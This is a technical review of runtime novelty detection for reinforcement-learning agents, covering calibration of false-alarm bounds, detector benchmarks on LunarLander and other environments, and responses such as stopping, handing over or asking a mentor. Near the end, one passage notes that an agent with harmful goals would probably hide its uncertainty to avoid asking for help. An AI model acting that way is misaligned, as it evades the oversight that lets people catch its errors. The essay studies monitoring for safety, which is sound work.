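The rule works only if k is no larger than M, so the builder needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration episodes. That is 19 episodes for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. If the warehouse robot runs 200 episodes a day, a 5% rate allows about ten false stops a day. Limiting false stops to one a week would require at least 1,399 calibration episodes.

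A single threshold can be too lenient in quiet parts of an episode. Suppose the score is normally about 0.1 in the aisles and 0.6 while the robot docks. The threshold has to be above 0.6, so a score of 0.5 in an aisle raises no alarm, although it is five times the usual value there. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes the highest-score method as simple but conservative.

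*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which also monitors robot policies, varies the threshold during the episode. It computes the average score at each step from some of the calibration episodes and uses the others to measure how far a normal episode's score rises above that average. The bound still applies to the whole episode. As with ACTI's calibration by step number, this helps only if different episodes are similar at the same step.

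### Conditions on the false-alarm bound

The ranking argument assumes that the 100 episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Steps within an episode aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that taking one number from each episode avoids this problem, since whole episodes can be exchangeable even when their steps aren't.

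Ward and colleagues also list changes that break the assumption over long use, including hardware wear, sensor drift and shifts in operator behavior. A robot calibrated with new wheels may raise more false alarms six months later, and the builder would have to recalibrate it. Retraining the policy has the same effect.

The builder can also break the assumption by calibrating on the episodes the detector learned from. A detector usually gives those episodes low scores, which makes the threshold too low. Selecting which episodes to calibrate on also changes what the bound covers. Agia and colleagues calibrate on successful episodes, so their bound applies only to new successful episodes. That suits a failure detector, but a familiarity test should also accept a familiar kind of episode in which the robot runs out of time.

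The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can leave a builder with a true rate that is consistently too high. With 99 independent episodes and the 95th smallest score as the threshold, the true rate is typically within about two percentage points of 5%, but about 9% of builders would get a rate above 8%.

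If the builder instead chooses the 98th smallest score as the threshold, they can be about 96% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, but the detector will miss more unfamiliar states at this higher threshold. Bates and colleagues develop a method that gives this kind of assurance for every threshold at once, which is useful if the builder wants to adjust the threshold later.

### Why missed detections have no such bound

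Normal episodes show how high the score usually goes, but not how high it will go in an unfamiliar state. A detector that gives every state the same score satisfies the false-alarm bound without detecting any unfamiliar states.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless say their conformal procedure guarantees a detection rate. To promise a rate of 1 − δ, they set the threshold so that a share δ of their five networks' errors on normal transitions fall below it. With δ = 0.05, 95% of normal errors exceed the threshold. If errors on unfamiliar transitions are at least as large, at least 95% of them exceed it too.

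The detection rate therefore depends on an assumption that the calibration data can't confirm. That assumption fails for the density models that assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images. The threshold is also so low that each network alone would flag 95% of normal transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high promised detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, so they require all five networks to agree. But if each network can miss 5% of unfamiliar transitions, requiring agreement can lower the detection rate to as low as 75%. Raising δ to 0.95 raises the threshold enough that each network flags only 5% of normal transitions, but it also reduces the promised detection rate to 5%.

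Any detector that learns from familiar data alone faces deeper limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available test as its familiar data grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can do this if the unfamiliar data can be anything, because it may then overlap with the familiar data.

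For example, suppose the robot drove at 0 to 2 metres per second in training, and a faulty motor controller makes it drive at 1 to 3. A speed of 1.5 could come from normal driving or from the fault. The test should flag that speed if the fault is common and accept it if the fault is rare. The training record doesn't show how common the fault will be or which speeds it will produce.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even when the data never overlaps, under fairly mild conditions on the available tests. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Speeds and distances don't meet this condition, but the warehouse grid does, since a long enough record would contain every state that normal operation produces. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

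Extra assumptions can make the problem solvable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that unfamiliar data always lies more than some distance τ from the familiar region. Their algorithm accepts every state within τ of a recorded one, because no unfamiliar process could produce such a state under this assumption. This is the tolerance test with θ = τ. It never misses an unfamiliar state, and its false alarms become rarer as the record grows.

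In the warehouse, though, moving a crate by one cell can block the only aisle. If the builder wants the test to flag that state, τ must be less than one cell, and the tolerance test becomes an exact-visit test.

With examples of a problem, one can bound how often the detector misses problems of that kind. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates its monitor on runs in which people have labelled the moments it should detect. With a chosen probability, the monitor then detects every such moment in a new run from the same source.

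The warehouse builder could also record 99 episodes with a crate in the wrong aisle, take the highest score from each, and use the fifth smallest as the threshold. At least 95% of new episodes of that kind would reach it. If this threshold is higher than the one from the normal episodes, any value between them satisfies both bounds. If it is lower, no threshold for this detector satisfies both.

The second bound doesn't cover crates left in other places, people, or puddles. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) allows for some difference between calibration and deployment by loosening its bound on missed detections as the difference grows. To use that bound, someone has to know how large the difference is, which is hard if nobody has seen the new situation.

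### When anomalies are rare

A detector can catch nearly every anomaly and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. In their ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues report that at a threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, the detector with the fewest false alarms also flagged 12.8% of normal steps. Suppose one step in 1,000 is anomalous in deployment. A million steps then produce:

- 1,000 anomalous steps, of which the detector catches 950;
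- 999,000 normal steps, of which it flags about 128,000.

Only about 0.7% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% without lowering the detection rate.

Counting by episode gives a better ratio, because a fault usually affects many steps in a row. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a fault, and the detector catches 95% of those episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 10,000 episodes, it catches 95 of the 100 faulty episodes and raises false alarms in 495 normal ones, so about 16% of the episodes with an alarm contain a fault. An operator who checks six alarms and finds five false may start to ignore the rest.

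These ratios depend on how common anomalies are, and benchmarks usually aren't designed to reproduce real anomaly rates. Builders should estimate the anomaly rate at their own site, even roughly, before deciding whether a published false-alarm rate is acceptable.

### Four ways to measure a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three anomalous steps score 4, 7 and 9 and three normal steps score 2, 5 and 6. The anomalous step has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

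AUROC needs no threshold, so it can compare detectors whose scores have different units. But it covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all normal steps. It also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so most alarms can still be false when AUROC is high.

To compute the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, researchers find the threshold that 95% of anomalous scores reach, then count the share of normal scores that also reach it. A detector that does no better than chance has a rate of about 95%. A builder with no anomalous scores can't find this threshold, so the measure can compare detectors, but it doesn't show how any of them will perform at the threshold the builder sets.

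Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the next alarm. If no alarm follows, Mittag and colleagues count the rest of the episode as the delay. A short delay can be misleading, because a detector with many false alarms will soon raise one after the fault by chance. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of about 19 steps. In the later study by Mittag and colleagues, where thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of steps, only five of the fifteen detectors had a shorter average delay than that.

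The fourth measure corrects the first two. Many scores drift upwards during a normal episode, for instance because a lander's movements are harder to predict near the ground. As an extreme case, suppose a detector outputs only the number of steps since the start. If every fault begins at step 166 and continues to the end, every anomalous step scores higher than every normal step before it, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the detector receives no information about the fault.

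Matched-time comparison removes the step counter's advantage. For each faulty episode, the researchers run another with the same random seed but no fault. At each step after the fault begins, they compare the faulty episode's score with the scores of clean episodes at the same step. The step counter gives them all the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

The twins don't stay in the same states, though. Once an engine sticks, the faulty lander may tumble while its twin lands normally. A detector can then score well by flagging the tumbling without identifying the engine fault.

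### Eight detectors on LunarLander

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al., July 2026) uses these measures to compare eight detectors on one trained LunarLander policy. It trains each detector on 30 normal episodes, then tests it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Each test episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166.

Five of the faults altered observations that had already been recorded: random noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, a sudden shift in all readings, and a delay of several steps. The other four were applied while the lander was flying, because the policy's response affects what happens next. These were a stuck engine control, larger movements at every step, the same change introduced gradually, and a change that applied only when the main engine fired.

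| Detector | Mean AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Mean delay, out of 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
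| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM, which predicts each next state, had the highest AUROC but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal transitions held back from training. Many scores after a fault were higher than those of the clean twin but still below this threshold. When the lander's movements became larger, for example, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and an average delay of 297 steps, compared with 0.899 and 27 steps for the detector based on time-series features.

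Comparison with the clean twins showed that the Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast similar runs drift apart, was mostly detecting that time had passed. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 in the ordinary comparison to 0.539 in the matched-time comparison. It scored 0.812 even on clean episodes whose later steps were labelled "faulty".

Four of the five faults in the recorded observations were easy to detect. For noise, zeroed readings, shuffled readings and the sudden shift, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997 and raised an alarm within a step on average. For delayed observations, the best AUROC was only 0.697. For the change tied to the main engine, PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.636, but it raised no alarms after the fault in any of the 20 episodes.

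The strength of the fault also affects the score. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when the fault made each movement 15% larger, and 0.927 when it made each movement 2.2 times as large. A published AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how large the faults were.

A builder cannot safely compare AUROC figures from different papers either. Prashant and colleagues also tested PEDM on LunarLander, with changes to gravity, wind and actions, and reported an AUROC of 0.648. The difference from 0.874 could come from the faults, the policy, the scoring method or the software.

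### Six environments and fifteen detectors

Results from one policy in one simulated lander are a narrow basis for choosing a detector. Mittag and colleagues later published a larger study covering six environments: LunarLander, a swinging two-link arm, three simulated walking or running bodies, and a small version of Breakout. They trained ten policies in each environment and fitted the detectors separately for each policy.

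They also set the strength of each fault before running any detector, based on how much it changed the recorded data. This prevents researchers from picking strengths that favour their own method. Four faults passed their checks in every environment: noise, zeroed readings, a sudden shift in readings and a stuck control. The table gives averages over these four faults for some of the detectors.

| Detector | What it examines | Mean AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
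|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Single states | 0.715 | 61% | 47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Single states | 0.827 | 39% | 53 |
| Autoencoder | Single states | 0.861 | 33% | 31 |
| DEXTER | Windows of states | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |
| PEDM | Transitions | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| ACTI | Transitions, averaged over 20 steps | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |

The transition models did better, even though three of the four faults affect only the readings. Noise can leave a single reading plausible while making it inconsistent with the one before. The advantage was greatest for weak faults. At the lowest strength, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER.

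PEDM took 13 steps to raise an alarm here, compared with 272 in OOD-RL-Bench. The faults and environments differ, but much of the change probably comes from the threshold, which here was the 95th percentile of normal scores. That threshold also produces about 25 false alarms in a 500-step episode. Setting the threshold from each episode's highest value would probably give a delay between 13 and 272 steps. DEXTER+C, the only detector whose threshold was set this way, took 132 steps, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER. The two detectors also combine evidence differently, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

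The averages are high partly because they exclude the hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench, delayed observations and changes tied to one action. These faults failed the checks in four of the six environments, for instance because a stronger setting sometimes had less effect. In LunarLander and Breakout, where delayed observations could be tested, ACTI detected them with an AUROC of only about 0.68.

The study also shows how much the test method can change a conclusion. Giving the detector the agent's actions appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no clean twins, but the gain was only 0.01 with ten policies per environment and matched times. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, could distinguish early from late steps in episodes with no fault.

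All six environments are simulated, and every fault begins abruptly at a fixed time. The results still give good reason to start with a transition model and calibrate it on whole episodes if the main worry is a broken sensor or motor.

### What the benchmarks count as an anomaly

Both benchmarks label every step after an injected fault as anomalous. A familiarity test instead needs labels that show whether the agent visited each state in training.

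The two labels can disagree in either direction. If the lander's engine control sticks on the action the policy would have chosen anyway, the lander stays in familiar states, but every step counts as anomalous. A normal episode can also reach a state not seen in training. If the warehouse robot spends 2% of its normal steps in new states, a perfect exact-visit test would flag that 2%, and the benchmark would count those alarms as false.

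Labels based on success cause a similar problem. Agia and colleagues tested a lid-closing robot on boxes of unusual sizes, and it succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robot's inputs with its past experience raised an alarm in every successful run. These alarms were all counted as false, even though they may all have correctly indicated that the robot had not met such a box before.

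Prashant and colleagues came closer to testing familiarity. In an unchanged environment, they compared states the agent had visited often with states it had seldom visited, such as a lander moving at high speed. Their detector's AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.936 across four environments. But the rare states were not completely new, and their outcomes were less predictable than those of the common states, so the detector may have responded to the unpredictability.

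### Withholding part of the state space

A more direct test keeps the agent out of one region during training and then puts it there. The builder of the warehouse robot could withhold every state with a crate in the third aisle:

1. In training, never place a crate in the third aisle, and end the episode if the robot is about to push one in. The learning algorithm should treat this as running out of time, because otherwise the robot may learn to seek or avoid that push.
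2. Freeze the policy, fit the detector to the visited states and calibrate it on separate episodes that also stay out of the region.
3. Run test episodes with a crate in the third aisle and nothing else changed. Give each one a twin with the same layout, except that the crate is in a permitted aisle.
4. Count how many withheld episodes raise no alarm, how many twins raise one, and how many steps pass before each alarm.

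The states are withheld from the policy as well as the detector. Withholding them only from the detector is enough for tuning a setting such as β in the sine variant of RND. But if the policy had trained in the third aisle, its internal features might represent crates there well, and a detector that uses those features would be tested on a different task from the one in deployment.

A control experiment helps test whether unfamiliarity is causing the alarms. The builder trains a second agent in the same way but with the third aisle included, then fits the same kind of detector to its record. This detector should accept crates in the third aisle. If it still flags them, something else about the aisle, perhaps poor lighting, is causing the alarms, and the first result is weak evidence that the detector tracks familiarity.

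The builder should also report the results by distance from the nearest visited state. A tolerance test is designed to accept states just inside the withheld region, so a single average could make a sensible tolerance look like a failure. Misses deep inside the region are more worrying.

Withholding one region isn't enough, because a detector may flag a crate in a new aisle but not a new combination of familiar crates. Other trials could withhold every layout with crates on both sides of an aisle, every position of the loading bay in one corner, or every speed above a certain limit. If the detector misses none of 60 independent episodes from a region, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 5%, but only for that region.

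Each new region requires retraining the policy, which may be too expensive for a large robot model. A builder with a small budget could choose the two or three regions that most resemble the changes expected at the site. In the same test episodes, the builder can record how often the robot jams a crate or hits a wall, to see whether the alarms in each region would be worth stopping for.

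## Stopping, asking or handing over in an unfamiliar state

Detecting an unfamiliar state is useful only if the agent's response is safer than carrying on. The agent can stop, hand control to a simpler controller, ask a person, or act as it would in the most similar state from its training. The builder has to choose among these before deployment, because the right choice depends on where the agent operates and on who or what is available to help.

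### Stopping

The warehouse robot can stand in mid-aisle for an hour and lose only time, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit. Suppose it stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where approaching drivers can see only 100 metres ahead. A driver who arrives at 30 metres per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop, so would hit the car at about 15 metres per second. The car therefore has to keep driving until it reaches the hard shoulder, and some part of its software must still steer properly in the unfamiliar state. A helicopter or a two-legged robot has a similar difficulty, since it falls if its motors switch off.

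Stopping rarely solves the problem by itself, because the state remains unfamiliar and the alarm continues until somebody comes. A robot that stops halfway through pushing a crate may also leave it blocking the aisle.

A software-only agent stops by abandoning its task. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, describes a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues let 12 language models quit any of 144 simulated tasks that involved tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out bad consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the gain may come from the reminder to be careful rather than from quitting. The agents were also judging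 whether a situation was risky, which is different from whether it was unfamiliar.

An agent that stops in every unfamiliar state never finds out which ones it could have handled. Liaw and Plaut (2026) propose a way to find out without help. At each step, their agent either follows its trained policy or abstains for a reward of 0, and it sees the policy's reward only when it follows the policy. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward at one fully familiar point, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 5, following the policy at distance 2 from that point can lose at most 10, but at distance 100 it could lose nearly 500.

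The algorithm therefore tries the policy only near the familiar point, and gives up on any small region where the results are bad. It explores further out when it has more steps ahead. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes that each state arrives independently of the others, but each of a robot's states depends on the previous one.

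### Handing over to a trusted controller

A second controller can take over if it handles the unfamiliar state safely, even if it does the job badly. García and Fernández built their method, PI-SRL, around such a controller. Its first stage copies the controller as follows:

1. Start with an empty memory of cases, each of which will hold a state and an action.
2. At each step, find the stored state nearest to the current one.
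3. If it lies within the tolerance θ, take the stored action.
4. If it doesn't, let the controller choose the action, and store the state and that action as a new case.
5. After each episode, delete the least-used cases if the memory has grown past its limit.

In the second stage, the agent looks for improvements by adding a small random amount to the stored action in known states. In unknown states, the controller still takes over until the agent is back in a known state. If the episode's total reward comes within 5% of the best so far, the agent keeps the altered actions that did better than expected and adds the unknown states to its memory, so the set of known states grows outwards from the controller's demonstrations.

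The best evidence for the handover comes from helicopter hovering, a task with 12 state variables, four action variables and 6,000 steps per episode. The copy of the controller that García and Fernández made without a handover kept crashing. With the handover, a copy limited to 49,735 stored cases never crashed, and its reward averaged −85,130 per episode, compared with −78,036 for the original controller. In the second stage, moderate random changes raised the average to about −36,000 over 5,000 episodes, still without a crash. Changes ten times as large raised it to about −15,000 but caused some crashes.

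The second stage went less well on the car-parking task. Small random changes caused no collisions and improved the parking slightly. Changes 100 times as large gave the best total reward, but the car collided an average of 78.8 times in 500 attempts. The controller takes over only after the car has entered an unknown state, which may be too late to avoid a collision.

García and Fernández also tripled the random error in the car's steering and turned off the deliberate changes. The car now collided repeatedly using the same stored cases that had let it park without a collision, even though the controller still took over in every unknown state. The experiment doesn't separate collisions in known states from those after a handover. Either way, the combination of stored cases and controller was unsafe under the new conditions, despite the controller's safe record under the old ones.

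A fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has become unreliable. Richter and Roy's navigation robot normally steers with help from a neural network that interprets camera images. When an autoencoder classifies an image as novel, the robot reverts to a more cautious behaviour that doesn't rely on the network's prediction. If the fallback used the same network, a strange image could cause errors in both normal steering and the fallback.

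The builder must also decide when to hand control back. PI-SRL does so at the first known state, so a robot near the edge of the tolerance could switch back and forth at every step. Requiring, say, ten familiar states in a row would prevent most of this switching but would slow the work.

### Asking before acting

A person can resolve questions that no controller was built for, such as whether the robot may push a crate that someone has left by a fire door. Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, describe an agent that pauses for guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. Before each step in a small grid world, the agent examines the four neighbouring cells and counts how often it has already asked for guidance in identical surroundings. If that count is f, it asks with probability:

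pᶠ,

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the builder chooses. The first time, f is 0, so the agent always asks. With p = 0.5, it asks about ten times in 1,000 visits to the same surroundings. With p = 0.99, the more cautious of the two settings that Frye and Feige tried, it asks about 240 times.

When the agent asks for guidance, it proposes two different actions. The person, called the "parent", can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the parent rejects both, the agent proposes another pair. The agent then trains its policy to predict the parent's choices. Because f counts questions rather than visits, surroundings become familiar only after the parent has given guidance there.

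Frye and Feige report that their full method, which also uses later feedback on recorded behaviour, solved the safety problems in their grid worlds. But the parent was a program that always gave correct feedback, so the experiments don't show how well a tired or hurried person would do as the parent. The four-cell view would also be too narrow for the warehouse. A crate that blocks the aisle five cells ahead doesn't change the robot's immediate surroundings, so the robot might not ask until it reached the crate.

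People also take time to answer. Plaut points out that an agent must act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. Asking therefore works only where the robot can stop safely or has a controller that can operate it safely for a minute or two.

### Asking after the mistake

An agent may also ask at the wrong moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could improve a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of to the coin. The mentor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the next action. A run earned 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

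The first five signals came from the policy's output. A policy gives each action a probability, and an agent that doesn't know what to do might spread these probabilities more evenly. The agent asked for help if, for example, its top probability fell below a threshold taken from normal training levels. The agent did better with each of the five signals than with no help, and none was clearly better than the others. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

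Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map normal inputs close to a single point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It did better on the policy network's internal features than on the raw image, where it did barely better than the first five signals, perhaps because the coin fills so few pixels.

Neither version beat asking at random, which clearly outperformed the five output signals and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent reaches the coin.

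To find out how much better a signal could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks in the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Both did far better than every other method. The network given the raw image called the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The network given the policy's internal features called the mentor on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably didn't represent the coin. If so, no detector built on those features could register that the coin had moved.

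Developers usually can't train an agent in the conditions it will later find unfamiliar, or with the expert it will later ask for help. *YRC-Bench*, a benchmark for this problem, therefore requires agents to learn when to call an expert without interacting with that expert during training.

In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level after the first request. Two simple methods worked best. One asked when the top probability was low, and the other asked with a fixed probability at each step. At 1% per step, the second has a 39% chance of asking within 50 steps and 87% within 200, so it mostly helps agents that have been at the task for a long time. More elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

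Plaut cautions that the fixed-probability method works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. The method would be useless if the wrong goal were dangerous. The top-probability signal did badly in one study and well in the other, so its usefulness seems to depend on both the agent and how the handover works.

Language-model agents have a related weakness. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that leading coding agents solved 75–89% of tasks with full information but only 4–24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) reports that agents with partial information and a tool for asking a person reached at most about 30% on the same benchmark. Elfeki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can close the gap, which suggests that agents can learn when to ask.

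### How often a cautious agent has to ask

An agent that learns only by trying things can't avoid every fatal mistake. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting ruin, nothing in its experience shows which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a mentor can solve this problem under certain assumptions. Their agent works as follows:

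1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for states in which the mentor recommended that action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

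Familiarity here depends on the action as well as the state. If the mentor recommended "west" in a nearby state and the algorithm proposes "east", the agent has no nearby example of the mentor recommending "east", so it asks the mentor.

The main assumption is that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent follows the mentor's advice for a state at distance d instead of its advice for the current state, the chance of avoiding disaster is assumed to change by at most L × d. With L = 0.02 per metre, using advice from half a metre away adds at most one percentage point of risk. If distance simply counts cells, the assumption fails when a crate moves one cell and blocks the only aisle.

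Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the state would place the open and the blocked aisle far apart, and that the agent needs only the resulting distances. The difficulty then lies in computing those distances, and they acknowledge that doing so perfectly is like having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state, that a mentor is always available, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the proof compares the agent's reward with the mentor's.

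Under these assumptions, over T steps with n state variables, the number of questions grows no faster than roughly:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor has nearly the same limit. Dividing the formula by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks:

| State variables | Share after a million steps | Share after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
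| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 12 | 59% | 45% |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the share falls but not its actual value. The share always approaches zero, so the agent eventually acts almost entirely on its own. But with 12 variables, as on the warehouse floor, the share takes 10²⁶ steps to fall to 10%.

The limit covers the worst case, in which an agent with no experience has to spread its questions over the whole state space. Plaut and colleagues expect that an agent that starts with existing data would ask considerably fewer questions. The warehouse robot would have such data from its training.

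Some form of the assumption about the mentor's policy is also necessary. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* shows that in general an agent must either keep asking on a fixed share of its steps or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

These methods depend on the agent asking when it should. Plaut concedes that an agent with harmful goals would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. The approach is meant for training agents to be cautious, not for catching harmful ones after deployment. A builder worried about such agents should run the familiarity test in separate software that can stop the agent without its cooperation.

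### Acting as in the nearest familiar state

A program can also change the state it gives to the policy, rather than who is in control. *Modifying RL Policies with Imagined Actions* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2023) proposed this for robots that share control with a person. Its algorithm, IODA, stores the states from runs that the user has watched. If a detector flags the current state as unlike these, IODA gives the policy the nearest stored state instead. The robot then behaves as the user has seen it behave before.

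In a simulation, a program acting as the user steered a robot left and right while the policy controlled its forward movement. The aim was to visit points outside the robot's training area. The robot reached every point with IODA, but it reached both of its goals only half the time with the unaltered policy.

In *Imagining In-distribution States*, Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024) then tested IODA with 18 people and a real robot arm. The arm had learned to carry a cup without spilling. Participants watched it do this, then tried to use it to water flowers. The policy moved a cup of beads past five containers while the participant tilted the cup, trying to pour the same amount into each. Tilting the cup put the policy in states that had not occurred in any of its successful runs.

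Each participant tried three versions, in varying order: the unaltered policy, IODA, and one that stopped the arm whenever beads were spilling. The researchers scored each attempt by adding up how many grams each container fell short of 68. If the containers held 68, 68, 100, 40 and 30 grams, the shortfall would be 28 + 38 = 66 grams.

IODA gave a much smaller shortfall than the unaltered policy, which often moved the cup away from the flower bed once it tilted. Its advantage over stopping was less certain (p ≈ 0.02). In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about three times as likely if the two versions differed as if they didn't, which is fairly weak evidence. Participants also said IODA matched their expectations better than stopping did, and they finished sooner with it. When the arm stopped mid-pour, the beads kept falling into the container below until the participant reacted.

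In this task, the person wanted the robot to carry on, and the movement for the nearest familiar state was the right one. Neither is true when a crate blocks the aisle. The nearest familiar state may be one with the crate in its usual place and the aisle clear, in which case the policy would drive the robot into the crate. The helicopter copy that kept crashing also took the action of the nearest stored state, however distant. IODA can make a robot more predictable to someone watching it, but it is a poor response to an alarm when nobody is watching.

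### When an alarm is worth an interruption

Stopping, asking for help or handing over takes time, which is wasted if the alarm was false. If 50 warehouse robots share one helper, each robot raises ten false alarms a day and each request takes three minutes, the false alarms alone would take 25 hours of work a day. In an eight-hour shift, one person could handle 160 requests, enough for 16 robots, if the requests never overlapped.

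Frequent false alarms can also make the helper careless. If the helper approves every request without looking, the interruptions are as disruptive as before but prevent few mistakes. A builder can check for this by occasionally staging requests that the helper should reject and recording how often the helper rejects them.

Other alarms come too late for any response to help. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, takes 20 steps a second and has a detector that needs 11 steps to detect a fault, the average for ACTI in the larger benchmark. The robot travels 1.1 metres before the alarm and another metre while it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If a ledge is less than 2.1 metres ahead when the fault begins, the robot goes over it. The builder can only lower the robot's speed near ledges, find a faster detector or keep the robot away from ledges.

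When there is still time to act, a simple rule compares the expected costs. Let H be the cost of the harm, C the cost of asking, p the chance of harm if the agent carries on, and q the chance of harm if it asks. Asking is worthwhile if C + qH < pH, or:

p > q + C/H.

Suppose a jammed crate costs $1,000, a request for help costs $2 in wages and lost time, and a careful helper still lets 0.3% of cases end in a jam. The robot should then ask for help when the chance of a jam if it acts alone is above 0.5%, which is the helper's 0.3% plus 0.2% for the request ($2 out of $1,000).

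An alarm indicates that a state is unfamiliar, not that it is harmful, so it doesn't give p directly. If one in six alarms occurs in a state that is actually unfamiliar, and the robot jams a crate in 10% of unfamiliar states but only 0.1% of familiar ones, then p = (1/6 × 10%) + (5/6 × 0.1%), or 1.75%. The robot should ask, even though most alarms are false and most unfamiliar states are harmless.

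The same calculation can compare all the available responses. The figures for the last two are also invented for illustration:

| Response | Cost of the response | Chance of a jam | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | 1.75% | $17.50 |
| Ask a careful helper | $2 | 0.3% | $5 |
| Let a slow, simple controller finish the route | $1 | 0.8% | $9 |
| Stop until the end of the shift | $40 | 0.1% | $41 |

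If the helper is busy and the wait costs another $10, the expected cost of asking rises to $15 and the slow controller becomes the best choice. An inattentive helper also raises the expected cost. If the helper approves half the requests without looking, the chance of a jam is about 1.03% and the expected cost is $12.25. If the helper approves nine in ten without looking, the expected cost is $18.05, which is worse than never asking.

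The rule also leads to different decisions for the Humanoid and Ant agents in the relay-race experiment. If asking for help were a twentieth as bad as a fall and always prevented one, the threshold would be 5%. That is far below Humanoid's failure rate in unfamiliar states but above Ant's, so Humanoid should ask for help and Ant should carry on.

For very serious harm, the threshold is too low to be useful. If the harm is an injury valued at $10 million, C/H is one in five million. By the rule of three, the robot would need about 15 million harmless passes through a single state to show that the risk there is below that, so it would have to ask almost everywhere. Keeping people out of the aisles would be more practical.

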